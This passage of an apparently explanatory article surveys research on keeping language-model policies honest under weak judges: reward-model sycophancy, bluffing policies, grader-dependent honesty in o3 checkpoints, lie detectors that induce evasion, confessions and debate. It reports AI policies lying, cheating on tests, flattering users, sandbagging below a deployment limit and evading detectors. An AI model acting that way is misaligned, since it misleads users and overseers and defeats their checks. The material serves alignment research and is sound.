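A developer could also reward the policy for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Its experiments used rewards that a program could verify. With a judge that catches only 17% of errors and a penalty of 1, the reward for "I don't know" would have to be 0.83, almost as high as for a correct answer, to restore the 50% threshold.

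### Schulman's argument about rankings

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk on truthfulness that reinforcement learning could teach a model when to express uncertainty, but that the usual reward models were poorly suited to it. As The Decoder reported, these reward models learn from rankings, which show which of two answers is better but not by how much. Schulman added that raters often lack the information to verify a claim, so they reward what sounds right.

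Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the correct answer ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 points higher. Suppose they prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 60% of the time, because they often miss the error. The model then learns to score "I don't know" only ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.4 points higher than the wrong answer. As a result, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.4/(2.9 + 0.4), or about 12%.

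If raters caught more errors, the threshold would rise. But it would still depend on how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, not on how much harm an error does. A wrong drug dose and a wrong film date would get the same penalty if raters were equally consistent about both.

Goldberg, whose essay retells Schulman's argument, suggests a very high reward for correct answers, a fairly low reward for abstaining and a large penalty for wrong answers, but warns that this is hard to get right. He also argues that training a model only to imitate correct answers teaches it to lie, because the trainers don't know which answers the model knows.

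One reader of the essay pointed out that the InstructGPT policies trained only by imitation made things up less often than those also trained against the reward model. Another replied that this was true only of the 175B version. This fits the guessing argument, because the 175B policy was also the only one larger than its 6B reward model. However, the difference was small and there were only a few policy sizes, so this is weak evidence.

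### Flattery and confidence in reward models

Reward models' preferences can also discourage honesty directly. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. A reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should prefer right answers without the hedge and wrong answers with it. All five preferred wrong answers without the hedge. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

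The researchers also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, recorded which level the reward model scored highest, and calculated how closely these preferences tracked correctness. A third test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. For this test, they used only questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

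| Reward model | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 0.00 | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork 0.6B (Qwen3) | 0.07 | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen3) | 0.18 | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork 8B (Llama 3.1) | 0.35 | 31% | 89% |
| Allen AI 8B (Llama 3.1) | 0.27 | 58% | 99.6% |

The larger of the two Qwen3 models did better on all three measures, but the Allen AI 8B model was more sycophantic than the 0.6B one. Each reward model had already identified the correct answer, so lack of knowledge can't explain the sycophancy. A policy trained against such a model could get more reward by agreeing with the user than by correcting them, even when both the policy and the reward model can identify the correct answer.

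Correcting the models' internal activity, as was done for hedging, raised the confidence correlation of the 8B Qwen3 model from 0.18 to 0.39. But a correction of the same strength lowered the Llama-based Skywork model's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared neutral and flattering versions of answers to 100 users who had expressed an opinion. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and so did four scalar reward models of 2B to 27B parameters. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Using a more capable general-purpose model as the judge would therefore have rewarded flattery more often.

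Sycophancy also reached a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it began to flatter users extravagantly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* summarises OpenAI's explanation. The company had added a reward signal from a model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the other rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new model. Expert testers said something felt off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

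A bias in a reward model doesn't always appear in the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3B Llama policy against the 8B Llama-based Skywork reward model for 600 steps, and the policy's stated confidence and accuracy didn't change. When a penalty for long answers was added, the answers became shorter as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, an example of the substitution of one bias for another that the paper warns about. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

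Evidence that policies learn to mislead human raters is less secure than it once seemed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published in 2025, reported that they do. A later re-analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found bugs in the experiments and argued that they were serious enough to threaten the conclusions, though it had only partial evidence of how fixing them would change the results.

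### When training teaches a policy to bluff

Even an accurate checker can reward dishonesty if it can check only some kinds of claim. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained policies to say whether a Python function was correct. If the policy called the function buggy, it had to give an input on which the function failed, and a program checked the example. Tests can't prove a function correct, so the verdict "correct" always received a reward without any check, even when the policy was bluffing about a buggy function.

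Let b be the reward for "correct", r the reward for a valid example of a bug, and p the chance that the policy's example is valid. On a buggy function, the bluff earns b and the honest verdict earns p × r on average. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the policy would stay honest if p × r / b, measured before training, was above 1. With p at 0.7 and r at 1, it should stay honest if b is 0.6 but not if b is 0.8. The threshold for guessing also comes from comparing a certain reward with a risky one. Bottman and Oblomkov trace this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow and note that Kalai and colleagues applied it to language models in 2025.

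They tested the prediction on models of 1.5B to 3.8B parameters, using Python functions, logic puzzles and school maths. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant cases. In some runs just above 1, the policy became much less honest at first and then recovered. In the logic puzzles, the policy had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules, and only the verdict that it didn't follow needed valid evidence. At a ratio of 0.80, every run collapsed.

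Four runs at 0.95 also became less honest at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The policy had become better at producing valid evidence, so honesty again earned more reward than dishonesty. In four control runs, the honest verdict earned a random reward with the same initial average, whether or not the evidence was valid, and all four runs collapsed. A judge that can't tell valid evidence from invalid would resemble this random reward, because it would give the policy little reason to improve its evidence.

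Raising the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised most of the buggy functions but also started to call correct ones buggy. After 100 training steps, the share of correct functions they called correct had fallen from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

Too high a penalty for wrong answers can make a policy stop answering. In the maths runs, the policy could answer or say "I don't know", and it initially got 70% of its answers right. It kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but at about 9 it ended up attempting at most 3% of the problems. As Bottman and Oblomkov note, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also reports a policy that learned to abstain on everything under a harsh penalty. A penalty of 10.8 for a judge that catches 17% of errors therefore looks risky. If the judge caught 68% of errors in some subject, that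 penalty would make answering there worthwhile only when the policy was at least 87.5% sure.

Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the policies that collapsed on the logic puzzles had lost the ability to distinguish cases where the conclusion followed from cases where it didn't. Before training, they had fitted a probe to read the correct verdict from the model's internal activity. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still scored a case where the conclusion followed above one where it didn't in 92% to 99% of comparisons. The policies still represented the difference, even though they gave nearly every case the same verdict. A policy that had lost the ability would have written the same verdicts, so a text-only judge would have given it the same score.

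The models had kept the information needed for an honest answer, but it is harder to say from the probe what they believed. The probe's scores had shifted during training, so with its original cut-off it misclassified between 55% and 98% of the cases where the conclusion didn't follow.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

A policy may also be honest only because it expects the grader to reward honesty. Its answers would look the same as those of a policy whose honesty doesn't depend on expecting a reward, so a reward model would reinforce both equally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

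The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted, but not how models behave, so that the models couldn't just imitate behavior they had read about.

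Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

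The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader favored honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded that training had made it more honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The experiment is limited because invented documents may change more than the intended belief, and because OpenAI never released these checkpoints. In related tests of coding style, the researchers checked several other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and none accounted for it. In those tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively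 little.

A better judge would not necessarily remove this tendency. Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well, so training does not penalise it. If the policy later works where it expects no grader, or one it can fool, its past honesty scores are a poor guide to what it will do.

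## Training a larger reward model on a smaller model's labels

A developer can have a small judge label pairs of answers, train a large reward model on those labels, and train the policy against the large model's scores instead of the small judge's. The developer hopes the large model will learn the standard behind the labels and not the small judge's mistakes. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the large model (the student) ends up more accurate than the small model that labelled its data (the weak supervisor).

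This approach uses more compute than a small judge, because the large reward model has to score every answer during training. It makes sense when nobody can supply better labels than the smaller model's. The larger reward model has no direct access to the policy's beliefs either, but it shares more of the policy's knowledge, so it is more likely to detect a false claim.

### Performance gap recovered

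Researchers usually measure success by comparing three accuracies on the same test: the weak supervisor's, the student's, and the ceiling, which is the accuracy the same large model reaches when trained on true labels.

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 76%, and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered 6 of the 10 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 60%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover 0%, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative score. Researchers can only calculate this for tasks that already have true labels.

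### The 2023 experiment at OpenAI

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced this measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned larger models on those labels. The small model stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

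| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting preferences in ChatGPT's reward-model data | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Reward modelling had the worst result of the three tasks, and using a supervisor closer in size to the student didn't help much. Burns and colleagues left the reason open.

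They also tried several improvements, including an extra term in the training objective that favours confident predictions, even when these contradict the label. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The main claim in OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), was that a GPT-2-level model could bring out close to GPT-3.5-level performance in GPT-4. This claim is based on the language tasks, not on reward modelling.

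For reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the answers in the preference data, without labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered. Also stopping the training when accuracy on true labels peaked brought that share to between 30% and 40%, but a developer without true labels wouldn't know when to stop.

These models are now old, and the experiment measured only accuracy. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the students, so they did not test whether such reward models would withstand optimisation.

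### Random errors and systematic errors

A student can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 pairs of answers and gets 300 wrong at random. About 70% of the labels are then right for any kind of pair, so the Bradley-Terry penalty is lowest when the student scores the better answer ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher. Cleaner labels would increase this difference but wouldn't change its sign. A student that can recognise the better answer could therefore rank all 1,000 pairs correctly.

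Now suppose the 300 errors are exactly the pairs where the worse answer sounds more confident. The penalty is lowest when the student also prefers the confident answer in those pairs, so a student that fits the labels well makes the same 300 mistakes. More labels from the same supervisor would only make this pattern easier to learn.

Burns and colleagues compared errors the student could reproduce with random errors, using probes instead of whole models on science questions. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, it hardly improved on the supervisor. When the labels had the same overall accuracy but random errors, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In another test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so that the student could copy it. The average gap recovered on the language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the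 confidence term, it fell from around 80% to 5%.

A real supervisor's errors lie somewhere between these extremes. Larger students copied them less often than smaller students did, which suggests that one model's errors can be hard for another to fit. But when a student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to learn the errors. The reward model biases described earlier, such as favouring long or confident answers, are systematic and easy to detect, which may partly explain the poor result on reward modelling, though Burns and colleagues did not test this.

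### What the student already knows

A student model can overcome random errors in its labels only if it already represents the right concept in some form. Awano and Suzuki (2026) work this out mathematically for reward learning in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They treat each prompt-answer pair as a point in d-dimensional space. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each skill, and each part depends on a single direction in that space. Before training on any labels, the student already represents a much smaller subspace, of s dimensions, that contains the direction for the skill in question. The weak supervisor's labels only have to identify the direction within that subspace.

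Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of examples this takes grows as s^(3/2) and doesn't depend on d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d at 10,000 and s at 100, it takes on the order of 1,000 examples, compared with at least 10,000 for a model that hasn't learned the subspace. The student also keeps its other skills if enough of the network is used for them.

The theorem guarantees only that the student's error will fall to roughly the supervisor's. It explains how imperfect labels can efficiently bring out knowledge the student already has, but doesn't prove that the student will outperform its supervisor. It also covers only two-layer networks, and the supporting experiments use synthetic data.

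Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that the student in their model improves at first and then levels off. Their upper limit on its remaining error includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ measures the supervisor's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. Smaller training steps reduce the rest of the limit but not this term, which quadruples when the bias doubles.

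They also tested real language models on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. The students were built from 471 snapshots of two models of about 7B parameters. The snapshots were saved at different points in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The supervisors were 1B models from the same families. Students built from the earliest snapshots did not beat their supervisors. Those built from later snapshots did, but after a while their results only fluctuated with further pre-training. In one of the tests, how well a simple probe could read the concept from a snapshot explained about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy.

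### Testing on other preference data

The tests so far used held-out examples from the dataset the student trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) also tested reward models on preference data from other sources. The study used three helpfulness datasets (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Even datasets on the same subject differ a lot. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens, compared with 162 for Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people.

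For each dataset, Le and colleagues trained a small supervisor on half of the data, had it label the other half, and trained an 8B student on those labels. The supervisors were a 1B Llama model and a 1.7B Qwen model. They then tested each student on its own dataset and on the two other datasets about the same subject.

When the test and training examples came from the same dataset, the students were on average only 1.01 percentage points less accurate than an 8B model trained on true labels. When the test examples came from a different dataset, the students were 6.37 points less accurate than an 8B model trained on that dataset's true labels. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that the weak labels were almost as good as true ones.

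The table shows one of the worse cases, the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

| Test | 1B supervisor | 8B student, weak labels | 8B model, true HelpSteer3 labels | 8B model, true labels from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (home) | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student did little better than guessing and scored 18.2 points below the model in the last column. Training the student on true HelpSteer3 labels would have closed only 6.6 points of that gap, and the other 11.6 come from the change of dataset.

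On average, 5.22 of the 6.37 points lost on other datasets would still have been lost with true labels from the home dataset, and the weak labels added 1.15. Most of the loss therefore comes from the usual difficulty of generalising from limited labels, not from using a small labeller. The students' advantage over their supervisors also carried over to the other datasets. They beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests there, and their average lead was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on the home dataset.

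The performance gap recovered can also be misleading when the gap is small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and the student 88.79%. The student's gain of 0.82 points over the supervisor counts as recovering about 1,000% of the 0.08-point gap.

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset damages general knowledge that the student needs elsewhere. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal activity moves away from the original model's. It reduced the average away gap from 6.37 to 5.45 points, which removed most of the loss due to weak labels, and added about 14% to training time in a typical run. When choosing the best of four answers, students trained with ANCHOR were right 2.2 points more often than ordinary students. Choosing among four answers is very mild selection compared with a full training run.

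### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

A small judge may also have to label data unlike its training data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) first tested this with images in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained the supervisor on ordinary photographs and then had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor.

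Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors, because some are more accurate on unfamiliar data than others. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. It then trains on every example, using a weighted average of the supervisors' labels. Training adjusts these weights along with the student's parameters. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the highest weight, even though RAVEN sets the weights without true labels.

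Jeon and colleagues also tested RAVEN on preference data. They trained three 0.5B supervisors on helpfulness data, then used them to label pairs about harmlessness. They trained a 7B policy directly on these labels with DPO, and GPT-4o judged the results.

| Source of the labels | Win rate | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| *Weak model, for comparison* | 59.8% | |
| One supervisor | 61.4% | 22% |
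| Average of three supervisors | 62.7% | 41% |
| RAVEN with three supervisors | 64.0% | 59% |
| True labels | 67.0% | 100% |

The unfamiliar data may not have been the main problem here. Even with a supervisor that had learned about harmlessness, ordinary training recovered just 23%, though it had only a third as many examples. RAVEN also can't detect an error that all the supervisors share. The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, so they probably shared many errors.

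### Choosing which labels to trust

Doubtful labels can also be thrown away. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity at the end of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The network learns from questions with known answers. It then scores the supervisor's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the answers it scores highest. The table shows three results with Qwen3 models.

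| Task | Supervisor and student | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Same number of true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 0.6B and 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths | 1.7B and 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | 0.6B and 14B | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The filter helped little on the first two tasks, where unfiltered labels already worked well. It helped most in chess, where training on the trusted labels even worked better than training on true ones. This was partly because about 95% of the trusted labels were correct, and the choice of puzzles also mattered. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, still above the 39.9% from true labels on other puzzles.

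The filter did not always close the gap. With a 1B supervisor and a 13B student from the OLMo 2 family, training on trusted labels gave a chess score of 41.5%, compared with 54.5% for true labels. The filter also became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested only tasks with known solutions, so it is unclear whether the method would detect a judge's preference for long or confident answers.

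Even a correct estimate of each supervisor's accuracy may not identify the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that keep a fixed internal representation and learn a simple scoring rule on top of it. In their main case, the student's squared error is the error that would remain with true labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error. In one example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of their error.

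Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data, however plentiful, can't always show which supervisor to trust more, because two situations can look identical without true labels but require opposite choices. A developer therefore can't rely on RAVEN to always find the best supervisor, though it usually did in the experiments. A limited number of true labels can settle the choice. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation. A developer with too few expert labels to train a large reward model may still have enough to choose which small judges should label its data.

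## Giving a smaller judge more to go on

A judge that reads only a prompt and an answer can't tell whether the answer matches the policy's beliefs, and may lack the knowledge to tell whether it is right. A developer can leave the judge unchanged and give it more evidence, such as readings of the policy's internal activity, the policy's report of what it did, or another model's criticism of the answer. The judge can also pass uncertain cases to a stronger judge.

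### Lie detectors in preference labelling

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. A linear lie detector multiplies each number at one layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. To find the weights, a developer collects answers known to be truthful or deceptive and adjusts the weights until the deceptive ones score higher. The detector then flags any answer that scores above a chosen cut-off. The detector is tiny, but it doesn't need to store any facts because it uses information that a much larger model has already computed about the text.

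In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In one example, an AI assistant reads in an internal log that its app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

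The detector read the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and had simulated labellers compare the answers in the rest. They assumed that a cheap labeller who doesn't notice a lie tends to prefer it, so they gave an undetected lie a value of 2 and a truthful answer a value of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the undetected lie then has a 73% chance of being preferred to the truthful answer. When the detector flagged an answer, an expensive labeller reviewed it, and a lie caught this way had a value of −1.

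Cundy and Gleave trained policies on the resulting labels using either DPO or GRPO. With DPO, the policy learned from the fixed pairs. With GRPO, the policy wrote new answers, and a reward model trained on the same labels scored them. GPT-4o judged how often the trained policies lied. The table shows three of the policies.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers from the trained policy |
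|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model already lied in 22% of its answers, so the weaker DPO results show that training did little harm, not that it made the policy more honest.

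### What favoured honest policies

The most important condition was a high detection rate. Let t be the share of lies that the detector catches. A policy that lied without regard to the detector would earn, on average,

(1 − t) × 2 + t × (−1) = 2 − 3t

The truth earns 1, so honesty should earn more than the average lie whenever the detection rate t is above one third. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie earns only 0.29, yet the GRPO policy lied almost every time. Training had favoured the kind of lie that the detector missed, so the policy's lies earned more than average. The detector therefore has to catch far more than a third of lies for honesty to earn more.

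A high detection rate also leaves the reward model with few undetected lies to learn from. Cundy and Gleave measured this with a reward model trained directly on the values of 2, 1 and −1. When the detector caught 60% of lies, this model recognised about 70% of the rest as undetected. When the detector caught 88%, the model recognised about 35% of the rest, so its rewards gave the policy much less information about which lies would succeed. They doubt that this explains the whole change in the policies' behaviour.

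Training the reward model on the exact values helped it learn the labelling rule, including the detector's gaps. The policies then became honest only when the detection rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. A more capable reward model can therefore need a better lie detector.

Catching more lies means flagging more truthful answers by mistake. The detector could catch about 70% of lies while flagging one truthful answer in 1,000, and about 90% while flagging one in 100. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over a tenth of the truthful answers, and an expensive labeller would have to review every one of those answers.

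A strong KL penalty also helped keep the policy honest. At a detection rate of about 70%, the share of deceptive answers was close to zero with a stronger penalty and about 90% with a weaker one. The penalty can only preserve honesty that the starting policy already has. Developers who leave it out, as NVIDIA did for *Nemotron-Cascade*, would lose this protection.

Training on fixed answers helped too, probably because a DPO policy never gets to try new answers and learn which score well. Cundy and Gleave recommend training this way, with a detection rate above 90%, a policy kept strongly tied to a trusted honest model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in the labelling. In their own experiment, many of the deceptive GRPO policy's answers scored below the alarm's cut-off but well above truthful answers, so a separate monitor with a lower cut-off could have revealed the problem.

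### How far a lie detector can be trusted

In this dataset, an answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Other language models wrote the answers, and the detector read Llama's activity while Llama processed them. A high score therefore meant Llama had registered a contradiction, which any judge with access to the whole conversation might also notice. This experiment doesn't settle the harder question of whether a detector can recognise that a policy disbelieves its own claim about the world.

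Lie detection worked slightly better on larger models. The AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random truthful answer, rose from 0.981 for a 1B Llama model to 0.995 for a 70B one. This is encouraging for a small judge of a large policy, but Cundy and Gleave did not train a 70B policy. The 1B, 3B and 8B policies they did train showed no clear trend with size.

Training can also change a policy so much that an old detector gives wrong results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models in which the average AUC of deception probes on unfamiliar subjects fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, worse than the 0.5 that guessing would give. This happened even though the training never used the probes.

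One cause may be the probe's training examples. If a model always answers honestly, the truth and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. In experiments for *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes fitted only to honest cases had an AUC near zero when the model lied. Probes fitted to both honest and deceptive cases reached 1.0, even on a policy that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded it. The policy still held information about what was true, but developers need known examples of the model lying before they can find it.

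### Reward models that read the policy's hidden states

A reward model can also use the policy's internal activity when it scores an answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built one called R2M in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. R2M forms its usual internal summary of the prompt and answer, then uses an attention layer to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states, the numbers in its last layer. It scores the answer using a mixture of the two. At first the mixture contains only the usual summary, and the policy's share grows during training.

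After each policy update, R2M also retrains the attention layer and the final scoring layer. For each prompt, it uses the answers it scored highest and lowest as a new preference pair. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the retraining takes little compute.

Huang and colleagues trained two policies with an 8B Skywork reward model and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a language model picks the better answer. The table shows length-corrected win rates, all with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm.

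| Reward model | 3B Qwen policy | 8B Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| *Policy before this training* | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| Frozen, text only | 21.9% | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer retrained, text only | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| Hidden states without retraining | 15.8% | 24.4% |
| Hidden states with retraining (R2M) | 24.8% | 34.5% |

Hidden states made the reward model worse until it learned to use them. Replacing them with random noise lowered the Llama policy's win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, so they did carry useful information. R2M also became better at predicting held-out preference labels, reaching 77.4% accuracy after training with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary reward model.

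These gains are in predicting preferences, and Huang and colleagues did not measure honesty. The labels for retraining come from the reward model's own scores, so retraining doesn't teach it what the policy believes. The reward model was also at least as large as both policies. R2M shows that a judge can use a policy's hidden states, but whether a much smaller judge could use them to detect dishonesty remains untested.

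### Confessions

A simpler way to find out what a policy did is to ask it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the policy answers the user as usual and is then asked for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the policy lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

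A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete and accurate it is. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the policy can cheat, admit it and receive both rewards. The scoring therefore rewards the policy for revealing its cheating but doesn't stop it from cheating.

Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose that on a hard programming task, a policy has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a proper solution and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Denying the cheating might also fool the confession's grader 50% of the time. But the policy can instead admit it and show exactly how it cheated. If the grader confirms such admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheating has a higher expected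 reward than denying it.

OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. Users asked for texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the same judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The policy learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", regardless of the sentence's real length. The judge became worse at detecting wrong word counts, but the confessions became more accurate and, by the end of training, reported nearly every violation.

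OpenAI reports that a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to confess broke its instructions and failed to admit it in only 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. That is a share of all cases, including those without a violation. If the model broke its instructions in a fifth of cases, for instance, it would have failed to report 22% of its violations.

Most of the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the policy had not detected, so its confessions were honest but wrong. Confessions can help a small judge find the faults that a larger policy detects in its own work, but not the ones it misses.

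Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training with a newer version of the method. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. The change could reflect more careful reporting as much as greater honesty. When they gave a monitor the confessions instead of the policy's written reasoning, the monitor did worse in many cases. A policy may also answer honestly only about what the confession format asks for.

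### What the grader of a confession must be able to check

The weaker a grader is at finding faults, the better it has to be at confirming the faults a model admits. A false denial succeeds when the grader misses the fault, so denials succeed 32% of the time against a grader that catches 68% of faults and 83% of the time against one that catches 17%. Honesty is the better strategy only if the first grader confirms more than 32% of true admissions and the second more than 83%.

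Confirming a fault is often much easier than finding it. A judge that can't reliably check word counts throughout a letter may still be able to count the words in one sentence that the policy's confession points to. The judge also has to reject invented faults, because if it gave credit for every confession, a policy that had followed all its instructions would earn more reward by confessing falsely.

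Motives and beliefs are harder to confirm, which may explain one result in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Some models deliberately gave wrong answers in a test where the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Training made confessions worse on this test. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the limit. A grader can check answers against a key, but a wrong answer may not show why the model gave it. Barak and colleagues did not test whether this explains the result.

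### Debate with a weaker judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. A policy trained to get a high score has little incentive to point out its own mistakes, but an opponent has a reason to expose them. Proponents hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding it, so that a judge could follow a dispute between models more capable than itself.

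In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate using Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters. The judges were four models ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and with the judge answering alone.

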